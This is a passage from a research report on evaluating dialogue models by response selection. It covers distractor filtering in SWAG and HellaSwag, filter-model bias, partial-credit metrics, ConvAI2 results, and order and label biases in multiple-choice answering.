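Nine of the 14 models scored below chance on all three collections. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 6% means that something about the false continuations leads the model to choose them. One possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote both the profiles and the false continuations, so its continuations may follow from the profile more neatly than what the real person said. Yadav and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that models can describe a person's state of mind but can't use the description to predict behaviour, though they acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options.

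The items seem to be solvable. On a sample of 20, a professional counsellor got all of them right, while Gemini 3 Pro and a co-author with experience of such conversations each got 16. When the researchers changed the profiles so that the real continuation no longer fitted, Gemini 3 Pro correctly chose "none of the above" 80% to 95% of the time, so it wasn't simply recognising human writing.

Yadav and colleagues also restored some of the context for 100 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% with the profile alone, 42.9% with the profile and a summary of the conversation, and 65.0% with the full conversation. But GPT-5 and Mistral 24B scored only 22.5% and 15.8% even with the full conversation. The researchers conclude that these two models lack the necessary reasoning. A preference for GPT-4o's writing seems at least as plausible an explanation, because GPT-5 scored 95% on the counselling items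 with random distractors, without seeing the conversation. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and the comparison doesn't include today's strongest models.

### Picking distractors by likelihood

A language model can also choose distractors from a large pool by scoring them. A dialogue test built this way would take four steps:

1. Sample many replies to the context from a language model.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each reply with a filter model, which is the model that decides what enters the test.
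3. Keep the highest-scoring replies for a hard test, or the lowest-scoring ones for distractors that are safely wrong.
4. Have people remove the acceptable distractors, which are those that would have been good replies.

For the emergency call about a break-in, the highest-scoring samples would probably include "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?" Real operators ask both, so step 4 would remove them. The lowest-scoring samples might be garbled or about another subject, and so almost as easy to reject as random turns.

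Few published dialogue tests, if any, seem to choose their distractors purely by likelihood. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) comes close. It cuts remarks from recorded telephone calls after the main verb and compares each real ending with endings from a language model, sampled so that the two sets have similar distributions. But its purpose is to explain why speakers choose the words they do, not to test models.

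The best-documented earlier versions of the method use everyday events. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built questions from pairs of consecutive video captions, asking which ending came next. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote 1,023 other endings for each context, and the researchers selected the wrong answers from these using a procedure they called adversarial filtering.

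In each round, they trained a group of small classifiers on 80% of the items to tell real endings from generated ones. In the remaining 20%, they replaced up to two easily spotted generated endings per item with ones the classifiers scored as more likely to be real. After many rounds with new random splits, the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to nearly chance.

One of the classifiers used only the length of the text and its perplexity under a language model. Fooling that classifier alone did not lower the accuracy of the whole group. A generated ending can therefore have a normal likelihood and still be recognizable by its choice of words, so filtering by likelihood alone would probably leave such clues in the test.

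People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models of the time scored less than 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) traced BERT's high score to the model that had written the wrong endings. Its text was so unlike human writing that when they filtered it with BERT, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With wrong endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

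These better endings also confused people, who found the right ending to a video caption only 60% of the time. So the researchers had workers mark the wrong endings that seemed realistic, then replaced those endings, and repeated this until people scored 94%. On the finished test, which also includes passages from how-to articles, people scored 95.6% and the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%.

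Distractors that are hard for one generation of models can be easy for later ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine the 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. Gemini labelled 85.1% of them as having utterly implausible wrong endings, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" in a car. On a sample, its labels mostly agreed well with those of at least one human annotator. Qwen2.5 32B, a 2024 model, got about 84% of the items right when its answers were chosen by likelihood.

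### How realistic a distractor can be

The captions that people got right only 60% of the time are an example of a general problem. The derivation below, which is original to this report, makes the problem exact.

The argument for the context-corrected rule assumed that the distractors were random turns. Suppose instead that each one comes independently from some other distribution, $g(r \mid c)$, while the reference reply still comes from the distribution of real replies, $p(r \mid c)$. Replacing $p(r)$, the distribution of all turns, with $g(r \mid c)$ in that argument gives

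$$P(i \text{ is the reference}) = \frac{p(r_i \mid c)/g(r_i \mid c)}{\sum_{j} p(r_j \mid c)/g(r_j \mid c)}$$

The best possible chooser therefore picks the candidate with the highest ratio $p(r \mid c)/g(r \mid c)$. When the distractors are random turns, this is the context-corrected rule. When they are perfectly realistic, $g(r \mid c)$ equals $p(r \mid c)$ and every ratio is 1, so even a model that assigned every reply its exact probability could do no better than chance.

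In practice, some distractors will be realistic and others plainly wrong. Let a share $a$ of them come from the true distribution and the rest be replies that nobody would give. A perfect predictor rules out the impossible replies and guesses among the others, so its expected accuracy with $K$ candidates is

$$\frac{1-(1-a)^K}{Ka}$$

If realistic distractors can't be distinguished from the reference, the best expected accuracy with four candidates is 93% when one distractor in twenty is realistic, 47% when half are, and 25% when all are. A low score on a hard test can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the candidate list doesn't contain enough information to identify the reference.

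Removing the acceptable distractors raises this ceiling but changes what the test measures. Once people have taken out "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?", only the recorded question is a sensible reply to the caller. A model can then pass by recognising a good reply, without any information about what this operator tends to say, so the test measures quality and is not much use for checking a user simulator's fidelity. If the acceptable distractors stay in, the test still measures fidelity, but even a perfect simulator gets a low score.

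Because of the ratio, the best chooser must use $g$ as well as $p$, so a model can also raise its score by learning the distractor writer's style. This skill is useful for detecting machine text but has little to do with conversation.

### The bias against the filter model

Filtering by likelihood is also unfair to the model that does the filtering. Suppose this model imitates people so well that its samples are interchangeable with the real reply. A test builder draws 99 samples from it. If all 100 replies are ranked by the model's likelihood, the real reply is equally likely to land in any position. The builder then keeps three samples as distractors and tests the same model. The table, also an original calculation, shows the results for two ways of choosing those three.

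| Samples kept as distractors | Model picks the likeliest candidate | Model picks the least likely candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The three likeliest | 1% | 97% |
| Three at random | 25% | 25% |
| The three least likely | 97% | 1% |

In the hard version, likelihood scoring works only if the reference is the most likely of the 100 replies, which happens 1% of the time. In the safe version, it fails only if the reference is among the three least likely, so it succeeds 97% of the time. The two versions use the same model and samples and differ only in the builder's rule. The last column shows that a model could do very well on the hard version by always picking the candidate it finds least likely, even though this is an absurd way to predict conversation.

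Real replies and samples aren't fully interchangeable. Builders often sample in ways that favour likely text, which would make the reference rank first even less than 1% of the time. Other models would also score lower, to the extent that their likelihoods resemble the filter model's. A weaker model could outscore a stronger one just because its likelihoods are less like the filter model's.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used four existing tests of language understanding, none about dialogue, and removed whole items instead of choosing distractors. For each model used as a filter, they removed the items that simple classifiers built on that model could answer, then tested all 18 models on the rest.

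Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. When the tested model and the filter were built on the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The rest of the ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that change is noise, because a few items can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%.

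Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a test for which people wrote items to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large was the target in two of the three rounds, and it scored markedly below chance on those items, while most other models scored about at chance. The calculation predicts a below-chance score for a filter model, and random guessing alone can't explain one.

HellaSwag is a partial counterexample, since BERT-Large was the filter and still scored highest. But BERT-Large was also the strongest model in the comparison, and its accuracy rose when people replaced the realistic endings it had misclassified. The bias may have only reduced its lead. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models at once, which would spread the disadvantage but take more computation. They also advise against using the model that filtered a test to measure the test's difficulty.

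### Distractors that would have been good replies

Hedayatnia and colleagues' candidate replies came from templates and several small language models based on GPT-2. People judged 2,995 of the 9,293 candidates in the test set (32%) appropriate, compared with 19% in the larger training set, so the rate depends a good deal on the sample. If a builder used such replies as distractors without checking them, and 32% were as plausible as the reference, a perfect predictor would be about 61% accurate with four candidates, by the formula above.

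Today's models write far better replies. Raters judged more than 80% of every model's turns in the UPHELD dialogues reasonable, and at 80% the ceiling falls to 31%, barely above guessing. These ceilings are rough, because a perfect predictor could do somewhat better by recognizing reasonable replies that this speaker was unlikely to give.

Human checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In SWAG, workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely. The researchers discarded a generated ending if a worker called it gibberish or ranked it best, so an ending rated likely but not best could stay in as a distractor. People checked HellaSwag's video-caption items in several rounds, but Chizhov and colleagues still found more than one correct option in 11.7% of those items and in 8.0% of all HellaSwag items.

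An example in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes people walking around a track, one of whom stands looking into the distance. The official answer is that he runs down the track into a sand pit, but one distractor, that he raises his arm and walks off the track, seems just as reasonable. Someone who had seen the video would know the answer, but the text doesn't contain it.

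Filtering for items that models get wrong also raises the share of unfair items, those with a doubtful answer key. For two of their tests, Phang and colleagues had five people's original labels for each item. The stronger the filter, the more those people had disagreed about the remaining items. They had largely agreed on the items that were easy for every simple classifier.

One remedy is to have people judge every candidate. *Sequential Matching Network* (2016) did this for the Douban Conversation Corpus, a collection of Chinese online conversations, with three people judging each of the ten candidates retrieved per context. Several candidates could be correct. The paper dropped contexts where all or none of the candidates were correct, a third of the test set, because they couldn't separate good models from bad ones. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato,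 Akama and colleagues, 2020) instead removed distractors that were acceptable replies, along with those unrelated to the reference reply.

It takes less work to exclude the wrong options that score highest. For the Chinese part of its test, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) capped the score of wrong options to avoid second correct answers, and kept the five highest-scoring options below the cap. People then chose the most confusing of those. This would also work with likelihood, by keeping samples that are likely but not the most likely. The right cap would vary from turn to turn, however, because some remarks have many likely replies and others have few.

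### Partial credit for acceptable replies

Researchers can also leave acceptable distractors in the list and give them partial credit. In the Visual Dialog test, models answer questions about a picture by ranking 100 possible answers. For some questions, four people marked every answer they considered correct. An answer's relevance is the share of the four who marked it (*Large-scale Pretraining for Visual Dialog*, 2019).

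Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) considers only the position of the recorded answer. To use the relevance scores, the organisers added normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the answer in position $i$. Relevant answers count for less the further down the list they are.

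The two metrics can disagree about which model is better. Suppose the question is whether there is a dog in the picture, and the recorded answer is "Yes, I can see a dog". All four people accept a plain "Yes", and three accept the recorded answer. A model that ranks "Yes" first and the recorded answer second gets a perfect NDCG of 1 but a reciprocal rank of only 0.5. A model that reverses them gets a reciprocal rank of 1 and an NDCG of 0.94.

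The conflict also occurs with real models. *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog* (2021) reports that training on the graded labels greatly improves NDCG but lowers MRR. The organisers of a Visual Dialog competition picked winners on both metrics, so the paper combines models trained for each, with an adjustable balance between the two metrics.

*Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) attributes some of the conflict to personal habits. A person who gives long answers tends to do so throughout a conversation, so a model can raise its MRR by learning this habit and ranking "Yes" lower. The paper calls that an unreasonable penalty on a correct answer and prefers NDCG. That preference makes sense if the aim is to answer questions well, but a user simulator should learn that this person gives long answers, so MRR is the better measure for it.

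Graded labels also contain errors. *History for Visual Dialog* (2020) found by manual inspection that graders had marked the recorded answer as irrelevant in about 20% of the labelled training items and 10% of the validation items. It attributes this to mistakes in both the original conversations and the grading. Some carelessness is hard to avoid when graders must judge 100 answers per question, so a shorter list would probably give cleaner labels.

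## Whether selection accuracy tracks the quality of generated replies

A selection test does not evaluate the replies a chatbot writes, which are what its users read. Developers who compare chatbots by selection therefore have to assume that the ability to select good replies correlates with the ability to write them. Sato and colleagues state this assumption: "systems that can generate appropriate responses can also select appropriate responses." They propose selection as a cheap first round for choosing which systems human raters will evaluate.

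If the assumption holds, a system that selects badly must also write badly, but a system can select well without writing well. BERT-FP ranks replies well but can't write any, and a language model can rank the reference reply first while giving it a negligible probability. A high selection score is therefore weaker evidence about a system's writing than a low one.

### Ten systems and twenty systems

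Sato and colleagues used the first three turns of DailyDialog conversations as the context and the fourth as the reference reply. For each reference, they searched a collection of film subtitles for ten turns with similar content words. Five raters scored each retrieved turn from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the context, or 0 if it was ungrammatical. The team discarded a turn if three or more raters scored it at least 3, or if three or more scored it 0.

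The finished test has 1,019 items with three distractors each. In one item, a person asks a stranger to take a photo and shows them which button to press. The reference reply is "Do I have to focus it?" and one distractor is "Do not lose your focus!" TF-IDF, the word-matching method, got 46.1% of the items right, compared with 67.1% when random turns replaced the distractors.

When an item had extra distractors, the team built a second item from the same context and used one of the discarded acceptable turns as the right answer. Nobody said that turn in the recorded conversation, so the test measures quality rather than fidelity to the recording.

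They then trained ten dialogue systems on five million subtitle exchanges and took each system's most likely candidate as its choice. To get a human ranking, they had each system reply to 56 of the contexts, and five people rated every reply. A month earlier, the same team's Japanese conference paper, *対話応答選択による対話応答生成モデルの評価* (佐藤, 赤間 and colleagues, 2020), had described a larger experiment that used the same test with twenty systems, including versions of DialoGPT. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the systems and the human ranking.

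| Metric | Ten systems | Twenty systems |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.085 | −0.067 |
| BLEU-1 without the brevity penalty | not reported | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.073 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Selection, random distractors | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Selection, chosen distractors | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Half of the ratings against the other half | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The rank correlation of 0.48 is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.19); with ten systems, it would have to reach about 0.65. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.85, so selection accuracy could be anything from useless to excellent as a guide to reply quality.

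The correlation also depended heavily on which random distractors were used. Sato and colleagues drew 100 sets of them, and the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 with the same systems and contexts. The 0.43 in the table is the average. They count this instability against random distractors, which seems fair. But they built only one set of chosen distractors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 0.48 would change with a second set, and some of the random sets gave a higher correlation.

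The 0.87 agreement between the two halves of the ratings overstates the reliability of the human ranking, because both halves covered the same replies to the same 56 contexts. It shows that people judged those replies alike, but another 56 contexts might have produced a different ranking.

The twenty-system result is much better evidence. Its correlation of 0.76 is clearly significant, although the wider mix of systems probably made them easier to rank. But removing the brevity penalty raises BLEU-1's correlation from −0.45 to 0.68, which is level with selection from random distractors and not reliably different from 0.76. Most of BLEU's failure in this experiment therefore came from its penalty on short replies. The English paper doesn't report BLEU without the penalty, so it may overstate selection's advantage over word overlap.

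Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) again conclude in the journal version, *Evaluating Dialogue Response Generation Systems via Response Selection with Well-chosen False Candidates*, that selection with chosen distractors agrees with human ratings better than BLEU does. This is weak evidence for the method, since ordinary BLEU-1 correlated negatively with human ratings in both earlier versions. Chosen distractors had only a small advantage over random distractors and repaired overlap metrics, which are the comparisons that matter.

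### Predicting a particular bad reply

A selection test could rank systems correctly without helping to predict which of a system's replies will be bad. Sato (2024), in *Automatic Evaluation of Consistency in Dialogue System Responses*, examined this for replies that contradict the conversation so far. Researchers often test for such contradictions as Li and colleagues did, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two replies prepared in advance, one consistent and one contradictory.

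Sato found no correlation between such tests and human judgements for individual contexts. A model that preferred the consistent reply was no less likely to contradict itself when it wrote its own reply to the same context. This is because the contradiction a model would write is usually not the one a researcher prepared. Sato concludes that developers must examine generated replies, even though the best available detector of contradictions was right only 54% of the time on a yes-or-no decision.

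### The ConvAI2 competition

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which the team that came first on response selection did not come first in human ratings. The 23 teams built chatbots for small talk between strangers, and each chatbot had a short persona, such as an artist with four children. The organisers computed three automatic scores: perplexity, an F1 score for the words shared with the reference reply, and hits@1/20, which is Recall@1 with nineteen random distractors.

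The seven best teams qualified for a round of human evaluation, and six took part. Paid workers held 100 conversations with each system and rated how much they enjoyed each one from 1 to 4.

| System | Hits@1/20 | F1 | Perplexity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 17.1% | 17.8 | – | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 80.7% | 19.5 | 16.3 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 64.8% | – | – | 2.44 |
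| Organisers' retrieval baseline | 55.2% | 11.9 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 13.8% | 16.9 | 29.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | – | 16.0 | 29.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | – | 18.4 | 31.4 | 1.60 |
| Human partner | – | – | – | 3.48 |

Hugging Face won on all three automatic scores, but people clearly preferred Lost in Conversation, which had picked the reference reply only 17.1% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This looks like a counterexample to the assumption that models that generate good replies can also select them. It also shows the danger of using selection as a first round. Lost in Conversation had only the eighth-best hits score, so if the organisers had chosen seven teams by hits alone, they would have eliminated the eventual winner.

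The low score probably reflects how the teams built their models more than how well the models understood conversation. Four other teams with models that write their own replies scored between 10.9% and 13.8%. Little Baby and the organisers' baseline did far better because they were built to rank replies. Hugging Face's model had two output layers and could both rank and write replies, and the team chose to have it write them in conversation. If one layer ranked replies and the other wrote them, the 80.7% is weak evidence of how well the writing layer performed in conversation.

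Dinan and colleagues looked into why Hugging Face lost and found that its chatbot asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times. A selection test can hardly detect this fault, because each item starts from a conversation between two people, which contains none of the model's own earlier turns, and any single question may be a good reply.

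Most models' hits scores also fell when the organisers added the other speaker's last message to the candidates. That message is almost never a correct reply, but it shares many words with the context, like the distractors that models wrongly chose in CHARPEVAL.

In the competition, word overlap tracked reply quality no better than selection accuracy did. The organisers found that always answering "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 on F1, just above Hugging Face's 19.5. This is a real example of the strategy behind the invented reply "I to the".

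The competition can't show how well hits tracks enjoyment in general. Only five systems have both figures, so their rank correlation of about 0.36 could easily be due to chance. Dinan and colleagues say they had too little data to measure such correlations in depth. They suspect that the automatic scores can separate a hopeless model from a decent one but are less reliable for decent models that are close together.

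### Evidence from tasks with right answers

For dialogue, the case for selection rests mainly on one test set and some small systems from 2020 or earlier, and ConvAI2 is evidence against it. Larger comparisons exist for other tasks, but in those an answer is usually right or wrong and the one-to-many problem is much milder.

*From Understanding to Generation* compared tasks in which a model writes its answer with multiple-choice versions of the same tasks. They covered arithmetic problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and programming (HumanEval). In the multiple-choice versions, the researchers took the candidate with the highest length-corrected likelihood as the model's answer. They also scored the likelihood of the right answer alone, with no distractors. They wanted to monitor models during training with less computation, and the new formats cut computing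 time by a factor of more than 35 on average.

The researchers tested checkpoints from different stages of training for the eight models, all open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how well each low-compute score correlated with the quality of the written answers, first over the training of a single model (Pearson, averaged over models) and then in ranking the models (Spearman).

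| Task | Multiple choice, over training | Multiple choice, ranking models | Right answer's likelihood, over training | Right answer's likelihood, ranking models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Trivia | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Passage questions | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

The high correlations between multiple-choice and written scores over training are partly automatic. Almost every ability improves as a model trains, so almost any two tests will rise together. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice trivia questions with the very different exam questions in MMLU, the correlation with written trivia answers was 0.85, almost the same as before. Most of the agreement must therefore come from general improvement, and little of it from a link between selecting an answer and writing it.

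Another weakness is that the rankings may include only five models, not eight. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.10 for 0.80, which are the values for five models. If the calculations did use only five, a correlation of 0.80 isn't significant.

Harder distractors made little difference to the correlation over training. For trivia, a Llama model wrote "smart" distractors, such as other European countries when the answer was Norway. The correlation was 0.87 with these and 0.86 with random answers. For arithmetic, it was 0.71 with both. Random distractors ranked the small models better, while smart ones ranked the larger models slightly better. The researchers suggest that weak models give answers unrelated to the question, while better models make subtler mistakes. If so, random distractors should become less useful as models improve.

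Without distractors, the likelihood of the right answer was a much less reliable measure of the quality of generated answers. On the trivia questions, it fell during training while the written answers improved. The paper doesn't explain why, but the models may have come to expect a different form of answer, such as a full sentence, which would make every bare name less likely, right or wrong. Comparing candidates cancels a shift that affects them all equally. Arithmetic was the exception, with a correlation of 0.81 when the right answer included the working, but only 0.13 when it was the final number alone.

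This doesn't show that likelihood would fail in the same way on recorded conversation. A trivia model can answer correctly in words that differ from the answer key, but someone who wants to predict the words a person used has good reason to count unexpected wording as an error.

### Likelihood and free writing in Chronologic

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested whether models can write like people from 1831 to 1930. Some of their 866 questions ask models to fill a gap or write a passage that suits a particular author or publication, and 115 ask for a line of dialogue from a fictional character. With open models, they compared the per-token likelihood of the authentic text with that of several distractors. They also had models answer freely, and a Claude model judged the answers against authentic texts and distractors.

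The table gives scores out of 100. Talkie 1930 is a language model trained only on text written before 1930, while Qwen 2.5 was trained mostly on modern text.

| Model | Gap-filling, by likelihood | Gap-filling, written | Passages, by likelihood | Passages, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, base | 39.5 | 1.5 | 24.9 | 12.6 |
| Talkie 1930, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 6.3 | 23.8 | 32.9 |
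| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 20.2 |

On gap-filling, the two Talkie models are far ahead when scored by likelihood but come last when they have to write the answer. This is partly because a base model has never learned to follow instructions, so it does badly when it has to produce an answer in the requested form, whatever it knows about the period. The 72B model's written answers also came from its instruction-tuned version. On passages, the tuned Talkie model leads the Qwen models by both methods.

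The Qwen models' very low likelihood scores probably come from style. Long authentic answers contain old-fashioned prose to which a modern model assigns low probability, and modern models wrote many of the distractors. GPT-4o's false continuations in DialToM may have had the same advantage over real people's turns.

Underwood and colleagues think that likelihood scores measure how closely the model's probabilities resemble those of the period's writers, while written scores measure whether it can produce at least one suitable answer. This is close to the difference between fidelity and quality, and suggests that selection by likelihood may be a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's replies but still useful for judging a user simulator.

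### Models that write better than they select, and the reverse

*Chronologic* uses likelihood comparisons but avoids ordinary multiple choice, because multiple choice can substitute for a writing test only if recognising a good answer is about as hard as producing one. The evidence about which task is harder has changed direction in the past few years.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that models write better than they understand. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, three of them dialogue. Crowd workers judged whether the models' written answers were correct, and the models also had to pick the right answer from a list. In 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at selecting, and in seven of those, both models did.

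If that held generally, selection would be a poor first round of testing, because a model that writes good replies could fail it. But in an open conversation, a model that writes its own reply is marked correct for any suitable one, while a model that selects a reply is marked correct only for the one in the answer key. An acceptable distractor can therefore lower the selection score without affecting the writing score. This difference can't fully explain the result, because people did better with the same answer keys.

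The difficulty of the distractors mattered much more here than it did in *From Understanding to Generation*. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article every time when the wrong summaries were about unrelated subjects, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Its score fell much less on FaithDial, a set of conversations about supplied documents, so the drop on summaries may not be typical of dialogue.

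Newer models seem to show the opposite pattern, recognizing better answers than they can write. Underwood and colleagues collected answers that had scored below 0.5 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between its own answer and the authentic text. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model like that could do well on a selection test and still write weak answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes the same pattern as a matter of taste, in that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

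*UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that nobody has yet answered. It reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them, though the trend is noisy. It also found that a model that is better at answering questions isn't always better at checking answers. For example, OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These questions have checkable answers, and deciding whether a reply suits a conversation may be quite different. If checking also improves faster than producing in conversation, chatbots will reach the ceiling on selection tests while their replies still have plenty of room to improve.

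How the model makes its selection may also matter. *Chronologic* asked models for a judgement in its forced choices, whereas Sato and colleagues compared likelihoods, and the two methods can give different results for the same model. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's score for generating an answer with the score it gives when asked whether that answer is correct. Over whole sets of candidates, it found large gaps between the two scores in question answering, tasks about word meaning and next-word prediction.

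*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the advantage that common wording has, which Holtzman and colleagues described. A model that does badly under likelihood scoring may therefore still identify the right reply when asked directly.

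## Experiments on how language models answer multiple-choice items

Asking a model to name its choice avoids some problems of likelihood scoring but creates others, because the order and labels of the candidates can affect the answer. Researchers study these effects by changing an item's format while keeping its content. They have mostly used exam questions and passage completions, and none of the main experiments used dialogue items, so applying the results to response selection needs some justification.

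### Order and labels

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on exam and common-sense questions. In one experiment, they moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU item. Llama 30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% to 74.2%. Llama was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original order, but ahead when every answer was A.

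A model might favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels in one version and removed them in another, so that the model had to give the text of its choice. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across answer positions was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so most of its bias came from the letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options from Ukrainian legal exam items without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, chose the first option only 9% or 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers, so most of its bias didn't come from the letters.

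The most thorough practical correction is to show each item $K$ times, moving every candidate one place each time, and average the probabilities. Zheng and colleagues also propose a cheaper method called PriDe. It uses a small share of the items, such as 5%, to estimate how much the model favours each letter, then divides that preference out of the rest:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(r_i) \propto \frac{P(l_i \mid c, r_A, \dots, r_D)}{P_{\text{prior}}(l_i)}$$

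In the invented break-in example, the model gave 0.34 to A, the recorded question, and 0.56 to D, the question about injuries. Suppose it has a built-in preference of 0.40 for D and 0.20 for each of the other letters. The corrected scores are $0.34/0.20 = 1.70$ for A and $0.56/0.40 = 1.40$ for D, so the choice changes to A.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compared such corrections on 41 open-weight models and 12 sets of questions. One alternative to PriDe is to ask each question twice, with the options in the given order and in reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. The table gives results for items with at least three options.

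| Correction | Accuracy range as the right answer moves | Pairs of models that swap rank | Change in accuracy | Change in items with a stable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

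PriDe narrows the accuracy range but leaves the rankings just as unstable. Reversal makes answers change less often, partly because the model picks the same wrong option in every order. Consistency across orders therefore doesn't make an answer much more trustworthy.

Newer models are less sensitive to the position of the right answer on exam questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving the right answer on MMLU. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. A prompt to think step by step reduced the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. On the Chinese version, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with that prompt. The paper describes models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to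 position bias, but it tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek.

Accuracy can also stay about the same when individual answers change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 25% to 30% of small models' results, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For frontier models, the figure was between 0.5% and 6.2%.

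Dialogue items may be harder for models than these exams. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mostly when the model's top two options have similar probabilities, which is likely to happen when a distractor is also an acceptable reply. Strong models show order effects on difficult comparisons. In *Tampered ML* (2026), they often chose an original machine-learning study design over a flawed version in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most affected. But uncertainty doesn't always produce a large bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude five possible decisions in crisis scenarios, and it chose the first 22.1% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias.

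At a minimum, a dialogue test should put the reference reply in a random position, so that a model that always answers A scores at chance. Rotating the list also reduces the noise in single answers, but with ten candidates it takes ten runs per item. In an experiment on 20-option tasks described in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), correcting for label preference and averaging over rotations reduced the share of changed answers from 33% to under 20%, but took twenty times as much compute.

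### Answering without the question

If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, its score may not measure what the item is supposed to test. An options-only test checks for this by showing the model only the options, which in response selection means hiding the conversation.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test with four open models on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, compared with about 25% for guessing.

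Memory of the answer key doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers showed models the question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rose barely above the baseline in one case and not at all in the others. Some models seem to work out the missing question instead. The researchers asked Llama 2 to guess the question from the ARC options and then answer it. Among the 43 cases they examined in which it chose the right option and its question was answerable, 42% of the guessed questions meant the same as the original.

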